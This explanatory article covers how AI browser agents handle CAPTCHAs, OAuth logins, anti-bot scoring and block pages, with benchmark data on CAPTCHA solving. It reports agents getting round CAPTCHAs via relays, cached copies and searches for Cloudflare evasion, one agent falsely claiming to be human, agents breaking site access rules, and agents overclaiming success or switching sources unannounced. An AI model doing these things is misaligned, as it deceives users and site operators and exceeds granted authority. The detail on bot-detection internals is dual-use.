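# How AI agents handle CAPTCHAs, OAuth logins and anti-bot checks, and when they should stop

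## The barriers a browser agent meets

A browser agent is an AI model that operates a web browser by repeatedly reading the page and taking an action, such as a click. People use these agents to search for flights, fill in forms and fetch documents from online accounts. A barrier is any page or check that halts such a task until the visitor supplies something, such as a click, a password, consent or evidence of being a person. Some barriers are trivial, but others exist to keep software out, and an agent that can get past one of those does not necessarily have permission to do so.

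An agent can meet several barriers on a simple task, such as downloading a user's electricity bill for last month from the supplier's website. When the agent opens the site, a cookie banner covers the page. The account area then shows that the session, the period in which a site treats a browser as logged in, has expired. Sessions usually rely on a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with each request. The login button redirects the browser to a separate sign-in provider, which takes the password and then texts a code to the user's phone. Back on the supplier's site, the agent meets a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software, before it can download the bill. After the CAPTCHA, the site shows a page that reads "Access denied". An agent is unlikely to meet all six barriers in one task, but none of them is unusual.

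### How the agent works

Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's Gemini models, sets out the loop in four steps:

1. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the current page.
2. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click at certain coordinates, with a short statement of the reason for it.
3. The application carries out the action in the browser.
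4. The application takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, and the cycle repeats from step 2 until the task ends.

At step 2, a separate safety system may also label the action as allowed, needing the user's approval, or blocked. The model operates the browser only through ordinary software, so a developer can stop any action before it happens.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) divides the same cycle into perception, reasoning and action. During reasoning, the model chooses the next step based on the current screenshot and earlier screenshots and actions, which lets it adjust when an unexpected page appears.

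With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the company's Claude models can read a page's accessibility tree as well as screenshots. The tree is a structured text version of the page that lists its links, buttons and fields, each with a reference. In Anthropic's example, a documentation page becomes a list of five entries, including a "Getting started" link tagged ref_2, which the model can click by its reference without having to find it in a picture. The text often takes less processing than a screenshot, and a reference still works when the layout shifts. But the tree often has no useful entry for graphics that a page draws itself or for frames embedded from another domain, so the model uses screenshots and coordinates for those.

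An agent can miss a barrier if it doesn't check the result of each action. A model may return several actions at once, such as clicking a search box, typing and pressing Enter, all planned on the assumption that each one works. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and recommends telling the model to take a screenshot and evaluate it after every step. An agent that skips this check could click "Download" and report that it has saved the electricity bill, without noticing that the click only opened a CAPTCHA.

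The barriers also depend on whose browser the agent uses. An agent in the user's own browser inherits the user's logged-in sessions, while one in a separate browser starts with none. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a desktop product with a separate browser, which shares nothing from the user's browser unless the user chooses to. That is good for privacy, but the agent may get stuck at an electricity supplier's login page even if the user is already logged in there on the same laptop. The site also receives the network address of the machine running the browser. If that machine is a rented server, the request will not look as if it came from a customer at home.

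### Why sites resist automation, and how they decide

Website operators have good reasons to be wary of automated software. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on CAPTCHAs, lists fake accounts, scraping (copying) protected content, spam, abuse of promotions and endless repeated queries. Password guessing is another risk, since a program can try stolen passwords on a login form far faster than a person can type them. Software can also be used to buy tickets, and *ThermoCAPTCHA* (Paul, Hossen and Hei, 2026) uses a concert sale as its example of a purchase worth protecting. Most of these activities are harmful because software can repeat them on a large scale.

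An agent that fetches one bill for one customer does none of this, but the site cannot easily tell. According to the Amazon Web Services guide *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth*, agents often run into CAPTCHAs, rate limits and blocks because websites cannot reliably distinguish a legitimate agent from a malicious bot. Network addresses and the browser name sent with a request are both easy to fake.

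Many sites therefore leave the judgement to an anti-bot system, software that scores a visitor's connection, browser and behaviour and then admits, challenges or blocks the visitor. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, describes its system in *Bot scores*. Cloudflare gives each request a score from 1 to 99, where 1 means near certainty that the request came from software and 99 means near certainty that it came from a person. It labels scores from 2 to 29 "likely automated" and scores from 30 upwards "likely human", and keeps a separate category for bots it has verified as harmless, such as those of search engines.

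Several detection methods feed the score:

- **Known signatures.** The system compares every request with a database of malicious fingerprints, meaning combinations of technical traits that give away a particular program. A confident match produces a score of 1.
- **Machine learning.** A model trained on traffic from across Cloudflare's network estimates the probability that the visitor is human, using the request's headers (the technical details that a browser sends with it), the characteristics of the session and signals from the browser. It accounts for most detections.
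- **A script in the page.** A small, invisible program runs in the visitor's browser and looks for signs of automation, such as a browser with no visible window.
- **Comparison with normal traffic.** An optional method learns what is usual for one particular site and picks out requests that do not fit.

According to Cloudflare's *Bot detection engines*, the system combines detection methods because matching known signatures catches simple bots, but catching sophisticated ones requires machine learning and behavioural analysis. The system also sets a cookie that smooths the bot score across a visitor's requests, so a single odd request from a real customer affects it less.

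The site's owner writes rules that turn the score into a decision. The electricity supplier might admit anyone who scores 30 or more, challenge those between 2 and 29, and block those who score 1. Google's CAPTCHA service, reCAPTCHA, works similarly but scores visitors from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning more suspicion. In Google Cloud's example, visitors who score below 0.5 get a challenge, and owners can set other thresholds for login, signup or password resets. The same agent can therefore read a site's public pages without interruption but be challenged or blocked at the login form.

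A site owner can also respond to a low score without showing a puzzle. Google Cloud's *Choose the appropriate key type* suggests asking for an additional proof of identity, sending a post to a moderator, or slowing down visitors who may be scraping. Scores can also change because Cloudflare keeps retraining its model, so an agent that reached the bill in October may face a challenge in November even if the agent hasn't changed.

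Cloudflare's *How Challenges work* distinguishes three kinds of challenge: a full page that interrupts the visit, a small widget embedded in a form, and a script that runs without interrupting the visitor. Cloudflare notes elsewhere that most people who land on the full page don't have to do anything, because the check verifies them automatically. Only visitors whose browser shows non-human traits may have to interact with it. If they pass, their original request goes through, but if they fail they get another challenge page, so an agent with no retry limit could loop indefinitely.

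Cloudflare rejects the solution to a challenge if it arrives from a different network address than the one that received the challenge, and the visitor may then end up in a loop of challenges. So a user cannot clear such a check for an agent on a remote server by opening the same page at home. The user has to take control of the agent's own browser.

### CAPTCHAs and the token behind them

CAPTCHAs began as puzzles, and many now involve no puzzle at all. The main families are these:

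- **Distorted text.** The visitor types out warped letters or digits. This is the oldest family, and Paul and colleagues consider it easy prey for modern machine learning.
- **Image grids.** The visitor picks every picture that contains, say, a street sign.
- **Sliders and jigsaws.** The visitor drags a piece into a gap or turns a picture the right way up.
- **Checkboxes.** The visitor ticks "I'm not a robot". The tick may be enough, or an image grid may follow.
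- **Invisible scoring.** The visitor does nothing. In the account of *Aura-CAPTCHA* (2025), the third version of reCAPTCHA dropped puzzles for a score that draws on the visitor's interactions, device signals and browsing history.

CAPTCHAs take many forms. *BounTCHA* (2025) lists three-dimensional and video puzzles among them. The benchmark by Song and colleagues has ten puzzle types, which include clicking icons in a set order, restoring shuffled tiles, and solving small logic and arithmetic problems.

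The families overlap. Every type of reCAPTCHA that Google Cloud offers for websites returns a score, even those that show a checkbox or a picture puzzle. The site may therefore consider more than the puzzle, and a correct answer does not guarantee a good score.

Passing a CAPTCHA is weak evidence that a person is present. Google Cloud warns customers that advances in computer vision have made CAPTCHAs less useful for separating people from bots, that paid attackers can solve every type, and that some users with disabilities cannot complete them. Paul and colleagues put the going rate for human solvers at $1 to $4 per thousand CAPTCHAs. At those prices, a CAPTCHA mainly makes bulk abuse more expensive.

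Google's latest challenge for suspicious activity is a QR code, which Zhen (2026) announced in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*. It is meant to make automated fraud too expensive to be worthwhile. heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* explains that a shop might show the code during a risky order, and the customer would have to scan it with a smartphone. An agent that controls only a browser has no phone, so it can't complete the challenge by itself.

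Whatever the puzzle, the site gets the result through a token, a short-lived string of characters. Paul and colleagues trace its path using their ticket sale. The sales page loads a script from the CAPTCHA provider. The script sends the provider data on the visitor's behaviour, along with the answer to any puzzle, and the provider sends back a token. The browser submits the token with the order. The site's server then checks with the provider that the token is valid, using a secret key that the visitor never sees, and waits for the reply before accepting or rejecting the order.

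A reCAPTCHA token is valid for two minutes and can be checked only once, so that nobody can reuse an old one, according to Google's *Verifying the user's response*. Tokens from Turnstile, Cloudflare's embedded widget, last five minutes and are also meant for a single use, according to Cloudflare's *Validate the token*. If the agent takes too long to fill in a form after the user completes the CAPTCHA, the user may have to do it again.

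Cloudflare's reply to the site covers whether the check succeeded, when, on which site and, optionally, for which action. A valid token does not establish who the visitor is or whether the account holder has agreed to anything, so the site needs other barriers to establish these.

### What each barrier requires, and who can lift it

Barriers fall into five kinds, according to what each one requires and who is entitled to supply it. These two questions matter more to an agent than the technology behind the barrier. An agent may be able to pass a barrier without having the authority to do so, meaning permission given by the user or the site. Google's sample safety instructions for developers make the same distinction by forbidding the model to solve CAPTCHAs "even if you are capable".

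| What the barrier requires | Typical examples | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| A routine page action | A pop-up, a menu, a link that has moved | The agent |
| Proof of identity | A password, a texted code | The user |
| The user's consent | Terms of service, a request to share data | The user |
| Proof of being human | A CAPTCHA, a QR code to scan | The user in person, within the site's rules |
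| Nothing, because the site refuses access | A block page | The site |

The cookie banner in the electricity bill example is hard to classify. It looks like a routine obstacle, and if it has a button that declines optional cookies, the agent can dismiss it with one click without committing the user to anything. Clicking "Accept all", however, agrees to tracking on the user's behalf. Google's built-in safety policies don't distinguish between the two and call for the user to take over at any cookie banner. This is cautious, but it interrupts the user on a great many websites.

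An expired session requires proof of identity. If the user has already given the agent a password for this purpose, the agent may enter it. Otherwise the agent should stop and hand the step over to the user. A redirect to a sign-in provider may also require the user's consent. Many such redirects use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one application to act on their account at another service without sharing the password, and they can end on a page that lists permissions to approve. The password doesn't show that the user agrees to those permissions.

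A texted code is meant to show that whoever is logging in also has the account holder's phone. An agent with access to the user's messages might be able to read the code itself, but doing so without the user's permission defeats the purpose of the check. Google's documentation includes a more limited arrangement in which the user tells the agent to ask if it needs a second-factor code, and the developer gives the agent a function for handing back control.

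An agent that meets a CAPTCHA should also hand control to the user, rather than ask for approval and then solve it itself. Approval works well for a purchase, where the open question is whether the user wants it, but a CAPTCHA checks whether the visitor is a person. Even if the user solves it, the site's rules may still bar agents from the content behind it.

The last barrier is the block page. The user owns the account but does not run the website, so they have no authority to lift the block or tell the agent to get around it. The sensible response is for the agent to stop and report the refusal. The user can then log in without the agent or ask the supplier to send the bill another way. A rate limit is a milder refusal that ends after a wait set by the site. Some sites admit agents that sign their requests, which lets the site verify who runs them, but AWS stresses that site owners keep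 full control and may block signed traffic too.

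## How agents react to unexpected pages, compared with fixed scripts

People automated websites with fixed scripts long before browser agents existed, and many still do. A script for downloading the electricity bill opens a specified address, types the password into a specified field, clicks a specified button and saves the file, the same way every time. A browser agent instead chooses each action from the page in front of it, so it can sometimes handle a page that nobody planned for.

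### Where scripts fail, and where they do better

A script finds each button or field through a locator, an expression that identifies an element by, for example, its internal name. If developers change a button's internal name, the locator may match nothing, and the script stops even though the button still works for people. In *ReproBreak*, Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues (2026) reproduced this problem in four open-source projects that use scripts to test web pages. In each of 580 cases where a programmer had changed a locator, the researchers restored the old one and ran the test on the updated site. The test failed in 449 cases.

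A pop-up can also stop a script, because it covers the button and the script has no instruction for closing it. A programmer can prepare a script for some problems, but only those they foresee. For *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) wrote a script for a medical laboratory's website that logs in again if the session ends unexpectedly and has four ways of saving a report, which it tries in order.

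Schulz and colleagues also built an agent to do the same job of fetching mammography and breast ultrasound reports. They ran the script and the agent through a list of 69 patients twice, a week apart. The script took 16 seconds per patient and cost 3 cents per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost 19 cents. The script found every report in both rounds, while the agent missed five in the first round and none in the second. The agent ran on a small model, so a stronger one might miss fewer. The website's layout stayed the same throughout, so the comparison didn't test how each handles layout changes, where an agent should do better. For a site that rarely changes, a script is still cheaper and more predictable.

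### The steps of recovery

An agent that meets an unexpected page has to do four things to recover:

1. Notice that the page is not the expected one, for example because no file has appeared after a click on "Download".
2. Identify the page. A temporary server error, an expired session and a block page can all appear at the same point, and they call for different responses.
3. Choose a response, such as closing a pop-up, waiting, trying another link, asking the user or stopping.
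4. Check that the response worked. For the electricity bill, this means confirming that the file exists and covers the right month.

An agent that takes a permanent barrier for a temporary error will keep retrying. The third step also depends on the agent's authority.

### BrowserArena

Older tests provide little evidence about how agents handle barriers. WebVoyager, a widely used benchmark, left out websites that required a CAPTCHA or a login. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) instead let people submit their own tasks and ran them on the live web. The platform randomly picked two of five models to attempt each task with the same browser software. The person who submitted the task then watched a recording of each attempt, marked each step as correct or incorrect for its stated goal, explained what had gone wrong, and voted for the better agent. After discarding invalid responses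 and those affected by outages or logging problems, the researchers had 109 tasks from 98 people.

DeepSeek-R1 came first in the votes, although it was the only one of the five models that could not take screenshots as input and relied on the page's text. The votes are a rough guide, because when new participants judged 25 of the same tasks, their majority choice matched the original vote 63% of the time. Most of the disagreement was over what counted as a tie.

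The comments on individual steps were more informative. The team used language models to help group them and chose three recurring failures to study: agents got stuck on CAPTCHAs, failed to close pop-up banners, and went straight to a web address they expected to be useful instead of running a search that would have found an easier site. The team then built a larger set of tasks to provoke each failure.

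For CAPTCHAs, the team used 220 tasks on the travel site Expedia, which reliably challenged their agents. A language model read the record of each attempt and noted what the agent had tried. All five models used the following five responses, shown as a percentage of tasks:

| Response | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched Google for another link to the site | 100 | 95 | 61 | 77 | 43 |
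| Went directly to a likely address | 98 | 82 | 70 | 61 | 25 |
| Opened the site in a new tab | 60 | 52 | 70 | 12 | 5 |
| Switched to a different website | 5 | 32 | 23 | 60 | 15 |
| Reloaded the page | 4 | 28 | 12 | 2 | 9 |

The first two rows may include some ordinary navigation, since an agent has to reach Expedia before it can meet the CAPTCHA. The differences between models are still large. Claude 3.7 often gave up on Expedia and used another site. OpenAI's o4-mini rarely did, and tried the widest range of ways to reach Expedia, including stored copies of its pages and, in three tasks, a third-party relay. Anupam and colleagues take this as a sign that o4-mini is better at getting around CAPTCHAs, but they counted attempts, not successes, so the numbers only show that it tried more methods. The browser software also gave the agents no way to ask the user for help, so the test cannot show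 which models would have handed the CAPTCHA to the user.

For banners, the team used 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably showed a privacy notice. These are the results as numbers of tasks:

| Outcome | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent noticed the banner | 73 | 0 | 79 | 80 | 43 |
| Agent closed the banner | 13 | 0 | 14 | 6 | 2 |
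| Agent reported the task complete | 19 | 43 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Claude 3.7 noticed the banner every time but closed it in only six tasks. DeepSeek-R1 never noticed it, and reported success far more often than any other model. The data don't fully support Anupam and colleagues' conclusion that R1 consistently misleads users about closing banners. The tasks only involved finding information, and a banner that covers the screen does not necessarily hide the text R1 was reading. The team recorded whether the agent claimed to have finished, not whether its answer was right, so some of the 43 reports of success may have been accurate.

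The third failure rarely recurred. The team gave each model 100 trivia questions, and in 428 of the 500 attempts the agent began with a Google search. In only one attempt did it go straight to a Wikipedia page. It answered from memory in nine, and the other 62 attempts failed.

### Measurements from 2026

BrowserArena tested models from early 2025, which are now well out of date. More recent tests use newer models and run each task with and without a disturbance, which makes its effect easier to measure.

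*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten websites built for the study, scoring the agents on checkpoints within each task. On undisturbed pages, agents passed 54.3% of checkpoints on average. When the team altered the code behind the pages, for example by adding decoy elements and changing attributes, the figure fell only to 49.8%. Such changes can easily break a script's locators, so this is good evidence that agents adapt where scripts do not. With pop-ups, agents passed 43.0%. They did worst when some buttons needed a double click with no notice on the page, passing 26.2%. Even when the page displayed the new rule, they passed only 31.3%. The human testers, computer science graduate students, passed every checkpoint.

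In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks on copies of familiar services such as Gmail and Amazon, once without an added fault and once with one. A competent user could notice and work around the faults, which included server errors, near-identical products and false "Saved" messages. Among six agents that read the page as text, success rates fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points. The best agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 72.1% to 44.5%. On a subset of 140 tasks, people's success rate fell by 10.0 points at the first attempt and 5.7 when they repeated the task. The faults did not include expired sessions or rate limits, so the results provide little evidence about login barriers.

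In *AgentHeal*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested barriers that do not go away, including login walls, CAPTCHAs, paywalls and dead links. They ran 13 models on a simulated web and on recorded pages from real websites. An agent could succeed by finding an identical copy of the blocked page elsewhere. If only a different version existed, the agent could use it as long as it said so. If there was no legitimate substitute, it had to report the problem honestly. On the simulated web, average success fell from 89.4% without barriers to 43.7% with them. On the real pages, where substitutes were easier to find, average success with barriers was 63.4%, and the strongest model on those pages, GPT-6.1-Sol, reached 86.2%.

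### Common errors

Agents often repeat an action that has already failed. Yin and colleagues also tested three agents that saw only screenshots, and in most of the failures by two of them, the agent took the same action at least five times in a row. Extra steps don't help much. When the team allowed 50% more steps and more time for 36 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.7, 28 still failed. In the test by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash spent more than 37 steps on average on tasks with no legitimate solution, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol gave up in fewer than ten. Stopping early saves time and money and spares the website pointless requests.

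Agents also switch to another source without telling the user. Suppose a user asks for a figure from a published article that is behind a paywall. An agent may find an earlier draft online, but its figure could be different. Using the draft is reasonable if the agent says it is a draft. On Liu and colleagues' simulated web, where search results favoured misleading look-alikes, agents both chose an acceptable source and described it correctly in only 31.9% of the cases that tested this. The same problem arises when an agent leaves Expedia for another travel site. The user may be happy with a hotel price from elsewhere, but they asked for Expedia's price and need to know that this one came from another site.

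The most serious error is reporting success when the task has failed. Skyvern's *Web Bench*, a test with 5,750 tasks on 452 websites, describes agents that clicked "Submit" and assumed the form had gone through, even though a CAPTCHA had appeared. Skyvern sells a browser agent, and its own product came first on tasks such as logging in and filling out forms, so the rankings deserve some caution. But independent researchers have also found agents reporting success when they had failed.

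In 75% of the classified failures by text-reading agents in Yin and colleagues' tests, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing. In one, an agent had to return an item on the copy of Amazon. It submitted the request, received a false confirmation and stopped at the fifth step without checking the order. It should have reloaded the order page to check. Of all the disturbed runs that these agents declared finished, between 54% and 85% had failed, depending on the model. Those rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because about one run in six involved such a forged confirmation. Even without forged messages, Bai and colleagues found that agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved.

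Agents make false reports even when nothing blocks them, and newer models still do so. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review sets of files that they could open freely. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files. For Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models tested, that share was about 75%. These were not browser agents, but the result suggests that a user should have some evidence, such as a confirmation number or the saved file, before accepting any agent's word that a form went through.

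### When the unexpected page is a refusal

A script that reaches a block page usually fails, because it can only try a workaround if its programmer wrote one. An agent can look for another route itself, using the same ability that lets it close a banner or find a link that has moved. Skyvern reports, as a funny story, that an agent called Browser Use searched Google for ways to evade Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs.

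Tests score such behaviour differently. Skyvern counts a blocked website or an unsolved CAPTCHA as an infrastructure failure, which treats the site's refusal as a technical fault to fix. Liu and colleagues fail any run in which the agent breaks an access rule. The rules forbid, for example, solving a CAPTCHA on the user's behalf, extracting text from behind a paywall or disguising the agent's identity. The team did not give agents these rules in advance because it expected them to respect the restrictions that websites display. Agents broke the rules in 11.0% of runs on the simulated web and 17.7% of runs on real pages.

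The models that recover best do not always respect refusals. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the 27-billion-parameter version found a legitimate substitute four times as often as an older 8-billion-parameter one, but it also broke the rules nearly twice as often. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest violation rate on the simulated web, at 5.5%, but found a substitute in only 27.6% of the tasks that had one. GPT-6.1-Sol did well on both measures on the real pages, recovering in 95.5% of the solvable tasks and breaking the rules in 11.7% of runs. Unlike the agents in BrowserArena, all of these could ask the user for help, but they rarely did, even when only the user could remove the barrier.

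An agent needs to know why it cannot open a page before it looks for another way to the content, because the same action can be acceptable in one case and go too far in another. Liu and colleagues accept an archived copy as a proper substitute for a deleted page. Anupam and colleagues list the use of a web archive among the ways of avoiding a CAPTCHA, where the site is still there but requires proof that the visitor is a person.

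Clear instructions help agents follow access rules and complete tasks. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash a written version of the access rules and a checklist for its final report. Its violation rate on the simulated web fell from 11.0% to 8.3%, and its success rate on tasks with barriers rose from 57.8% to 70.7%. The agent still broke the rules in about one run in twelve, so a developer who wants to rule out an action has to block it in the software that controls the browser.

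## How often agents pass CAPTCHAs

AI models can now solve many CAPTCHAs. The best general-purpose model solved 90% of the puzzles in one 2026 benchmark and 69% in another. When one of these benchmarks also checked how the agent had moved and clicked, the best score was 45%. Results depend on the kind of puzzle, the software around the model and what the researchers count as a pass. They don't show whether an agent is permitted to solve a CAPTCHA.

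### Results from 2024 and 2025

Software could beat one common kind of CAPTCHA before browser agents became popular. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, a 2024 study, used image-recognition software to pass every picture challenge in its own test, according to Kiến Thức's *Vì sao CAPTCHA liên tục bắt tìm đèn giao thông?*. That software only had to recognize images, while a browser agent also has to find the puzzle on the page, read the instructions, operate the controls and notice whether it has passed.

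*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on the whole process. Its 225 puzzles covered 20 types, such as sliders, jigsaws and counting tasks, but excluded distorted text and simple picture recognition, which basic software could already handle. People solved 93.3%. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%, and the runners-up, which ran on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each solved 25.0%. Each agent tried each type only once, so one puzzle was probably worth about five percentage points. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between agents and people is too large to explain that way.

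For Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, the company tested three models from 2025 on a real service, Google's reCAPTCHA v2. This version uses image grids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got through in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. The agents had up to five challenges per trial and often took more because they lost count. Their success on individual challenges was lower, and depended on the type of grid:

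| Type of grid | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine images that stay the same | 47.1% | 56.3% | 22.7% |
| Nine images, with a new one replacing each image clicked | 21.2% | 13.3% | 2.1% |
| Sixteen squares, with objects that can span several | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

The refreshing images caused loops because an agent plans a set of clicks, carries them out and only then looks at the page again. The agents often chose the right squares, then found new images when they went to submit their answer. They mistook the change for an error and tried to undo or repeat their earlier clicks, and many ran out of time. They had been told in their instructions that some grids replace images.

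Roundtable builds systems for proving that a visitor is human, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It tested the agents on Google's own demonstration page. Real sites usually embed the CAPTCHA from another domain, which can make it harder for an agent to operate, so the test was easier in that respect than CAPTCHAs on many real sites.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. ZDNet Korea's *"나는 로봇이 아닙니다" 무너지다…AI가 캡차 83.9%까지 풀어냈다* describes a 2025 Columbia University study that used 1,839 puzzles of seven types. Commercial models solved an average of 15.7% when they had to answer immediately, while an agent the researchers built to solve CAPTCHAs averaged 83.9%.

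### Results from 2026

Newer models soon overtook the 40% score. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, February 2026) reported that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved every puzzle of one older type, which asks the visitor to pick out an animal. Leading models also solved 80% to 90% of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the visitor swaps two tiles to complete a line. The paper concluded that the protection offered by many current CAPTCHAs had collapsed.

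*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a larger test in September, had more mixed results. It tested agents on 200 new puzzles for each of the 20 CAPTCHA types that Luo and colleagues used. The agents saw only screenshots and had at most 15 steps per puzzle. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles, Gemini 3.5 Flash 69.2%, Claude Sonnet 4 55.6% and GPT-5.4 49.4%. A much smaller model solved 11.4% before the team trained it on such puzzles and 71.7% afterward.

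The averages hide large differences between puzzles:

| Puzzle | People | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out an animal | 98.0% | 90.5% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Swap tiles to complete a line | 100.0% | 93.5% | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Turn an object to match a picture | 100.0% | 70.0% | 40.5% | 22.0% |
| Select matching images in a grid | 65.5% | 62.5% | 39.5% | 64.0% |
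| Move a slider to the right place | 99.5% | 40.0% | 16.5% | 13.5% |
| Add up several dice | 83.0% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 9.0% |

On the image grid, probably the most familiar type, two of the models did almost as well as people, so a site could not tell them from people by their answers. The slider still separates agents from people well, at least for these models.

Song and colleagues looked at how scores change under more realistic conditions. They first ran eight models on ten types of puzzle on a clean page. They then added surrounding content to the page, made some of the puzzles harder, and finally checked the record of the agent's actions as well as its answer. These are the average success rates for the five strongest models:

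| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Actions checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The last two columns cover only five and eight of the ten types, respectively, so they are not strictly comparable with the first two. But the choice of puzzles does not explain the fall in the last column, since Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 88.0% on the same eight types without the check. Smaller differences deserve less weight because some results are erratic. For example, GPT-5.4 aligned sliders in 68.5% of attempts on clean pages and in every attempt on cluttered ones.

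GPT-5.4 scored 70.0% on Song and colleagues' clean pages but 49.4% on Zhang and colleagues' test, which shows how much a pass rate depends on the test. None of these studies included the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so today's best agents may well score higher.

### Where agents fail

Agents often find it easier to recognise what a picture shows than to count objects or identify their outlines. Four of the models that Song and colleagues tested read distorted text, the oldest kind of CAPTCHA, correctly every time. But Roundtable found that when an object spanned several squares of a reCAPTCHA grid, agents nearly always selected a perfect rectangle, whatever the object's shape.

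An agent can also identify the right target but fail to select it. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (2026) describes tests at Bern University of Applied Sciences in which models had to click the one coloured ring with a gap in it. One model correctly described the target as a cyan ring in the lower central area but could not give coordinates accurate enough to click it. In another puzzle, Grok found the insects in a grid of nine pictures but gave the wrong square numbers, once choosing a tenth square that did not exist. Precision also varies between models. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a click on an exact point, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 88.5% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4 in 15.5%.

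Puzzles with several steps require the agent to remember what it has already done. The hardest type in the test by Song and colleagues was clicking icons in a set order, which the eight models did correctly in 21.0% of attempts on average. Some agents forgot which icons they had clicked, submitted too early or kept repeating an answer that had already failed. Zhang and colleagues later trained a small model that at first averaged 56.6% on the four puzzle types that submit automatically but almost 0% on the other 16, because it rarely pressed the submit button.

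Agents also need to solve CAPTCHAs quickly, though most benchmarks give them plenty of time. Song and colleagues allowed 20 minutes per puzzle. On a live site, the challenge can expire while the agent is still deliberating. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) reports that this happened to a Claude model that Anthropic offers only to selected users. An agent that finishes in time must still submit the form before the token expires. More reasoning can therefore make an agent less likely to pass. Roundtable attributes GPT-5's low score largely to long deliberation and to repeatedly selecting and deselecting the same square.

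Finally, a correct answer may not be enough if the visitor's behaviour looks automated. The action check in the test by Song and colleagues rejected, for example, a slider that jumped to its destination instead of travelling there. Claude Opus 4.6 restored scrambled images in 96.5% of attempts without the check and in none with it. The researchers wrote the check's rules themselves and did not try to reproduce a commercial anti-bot system. They also published no human scores, so it is unclear how many real visitors the rules would reject.

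Commercial systems use more than movement to assess visitors. According to Kiến Thức, cookies and browsing history affected how many challenges a visitor had to complete in the 2024 study. The benchmarks that use simulated puzzles omit these signals, so an agent's success rate on a live site could be lower than its benchmark score if the system flags its browser as suspicious, or higher if the system lets it through without a puzzle.

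### The ChatGPT agent checkbox

An incident in July 2025 illustrates the second possibility. A Reddit user posted screenshots of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's browser agent, converting a video on a website. The agent ticked a Cloudflare checkbox meant to verify that the visitor was human, and wrote that this step was necessary to prove it was not a bot. The site then let it continue.

The case attracted attention because the agent's remark was absurd, but the click itself took little skill. Cloudflare also checks the browser and the connection, and this time it accepted them without showing a picture puzzle. The screenshots therefore show that an agent can pass a check based on such signals. This one success doesn't show whether the agent could have solved a puzzle, how often agents pass, or whether the website's owner was willing to admit them.

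More worryingly, the agent treated a request to prove it was human as a routine page action, like closing a pop-up. It then gave the site a false assurance on the user's behalf, when it could have handed the step to the user.

### What a CAPTCHA is still worth

A CAPTCHA can be useful even if software sometimes passes it. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original purpose of CAPTCHAs as economic: to set a task that is easy for a person but expensive to automate. By that standard, a CAPTCHA's usefulness depends on how much each automated pass costs.

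Liu, Luo and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that a CAPTCHA has failed if software passes it half the time, since a single success can expose sensitive data. Both views can be right, depending on what the CAPTCHA protects. Even a CAPTCHA that software often passes adds to the costs of someone creating 100,000 fake accounts, because they have to pay for every attempt. But it is a poor defence against someone trying to get into one particular account, who needs to pass only once.

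Agents pass more CAPTCHAs when they can retry, so a site that allows unlimited attempts gets much less protection than first-attempt scores suggest. In its first stage of training, the small model built by Zhang and colleagues passed 70.5% of puzzles on the first attempt and 86.0% within five. On sliders, its pass rate rose from 42.2% to 91.0%.

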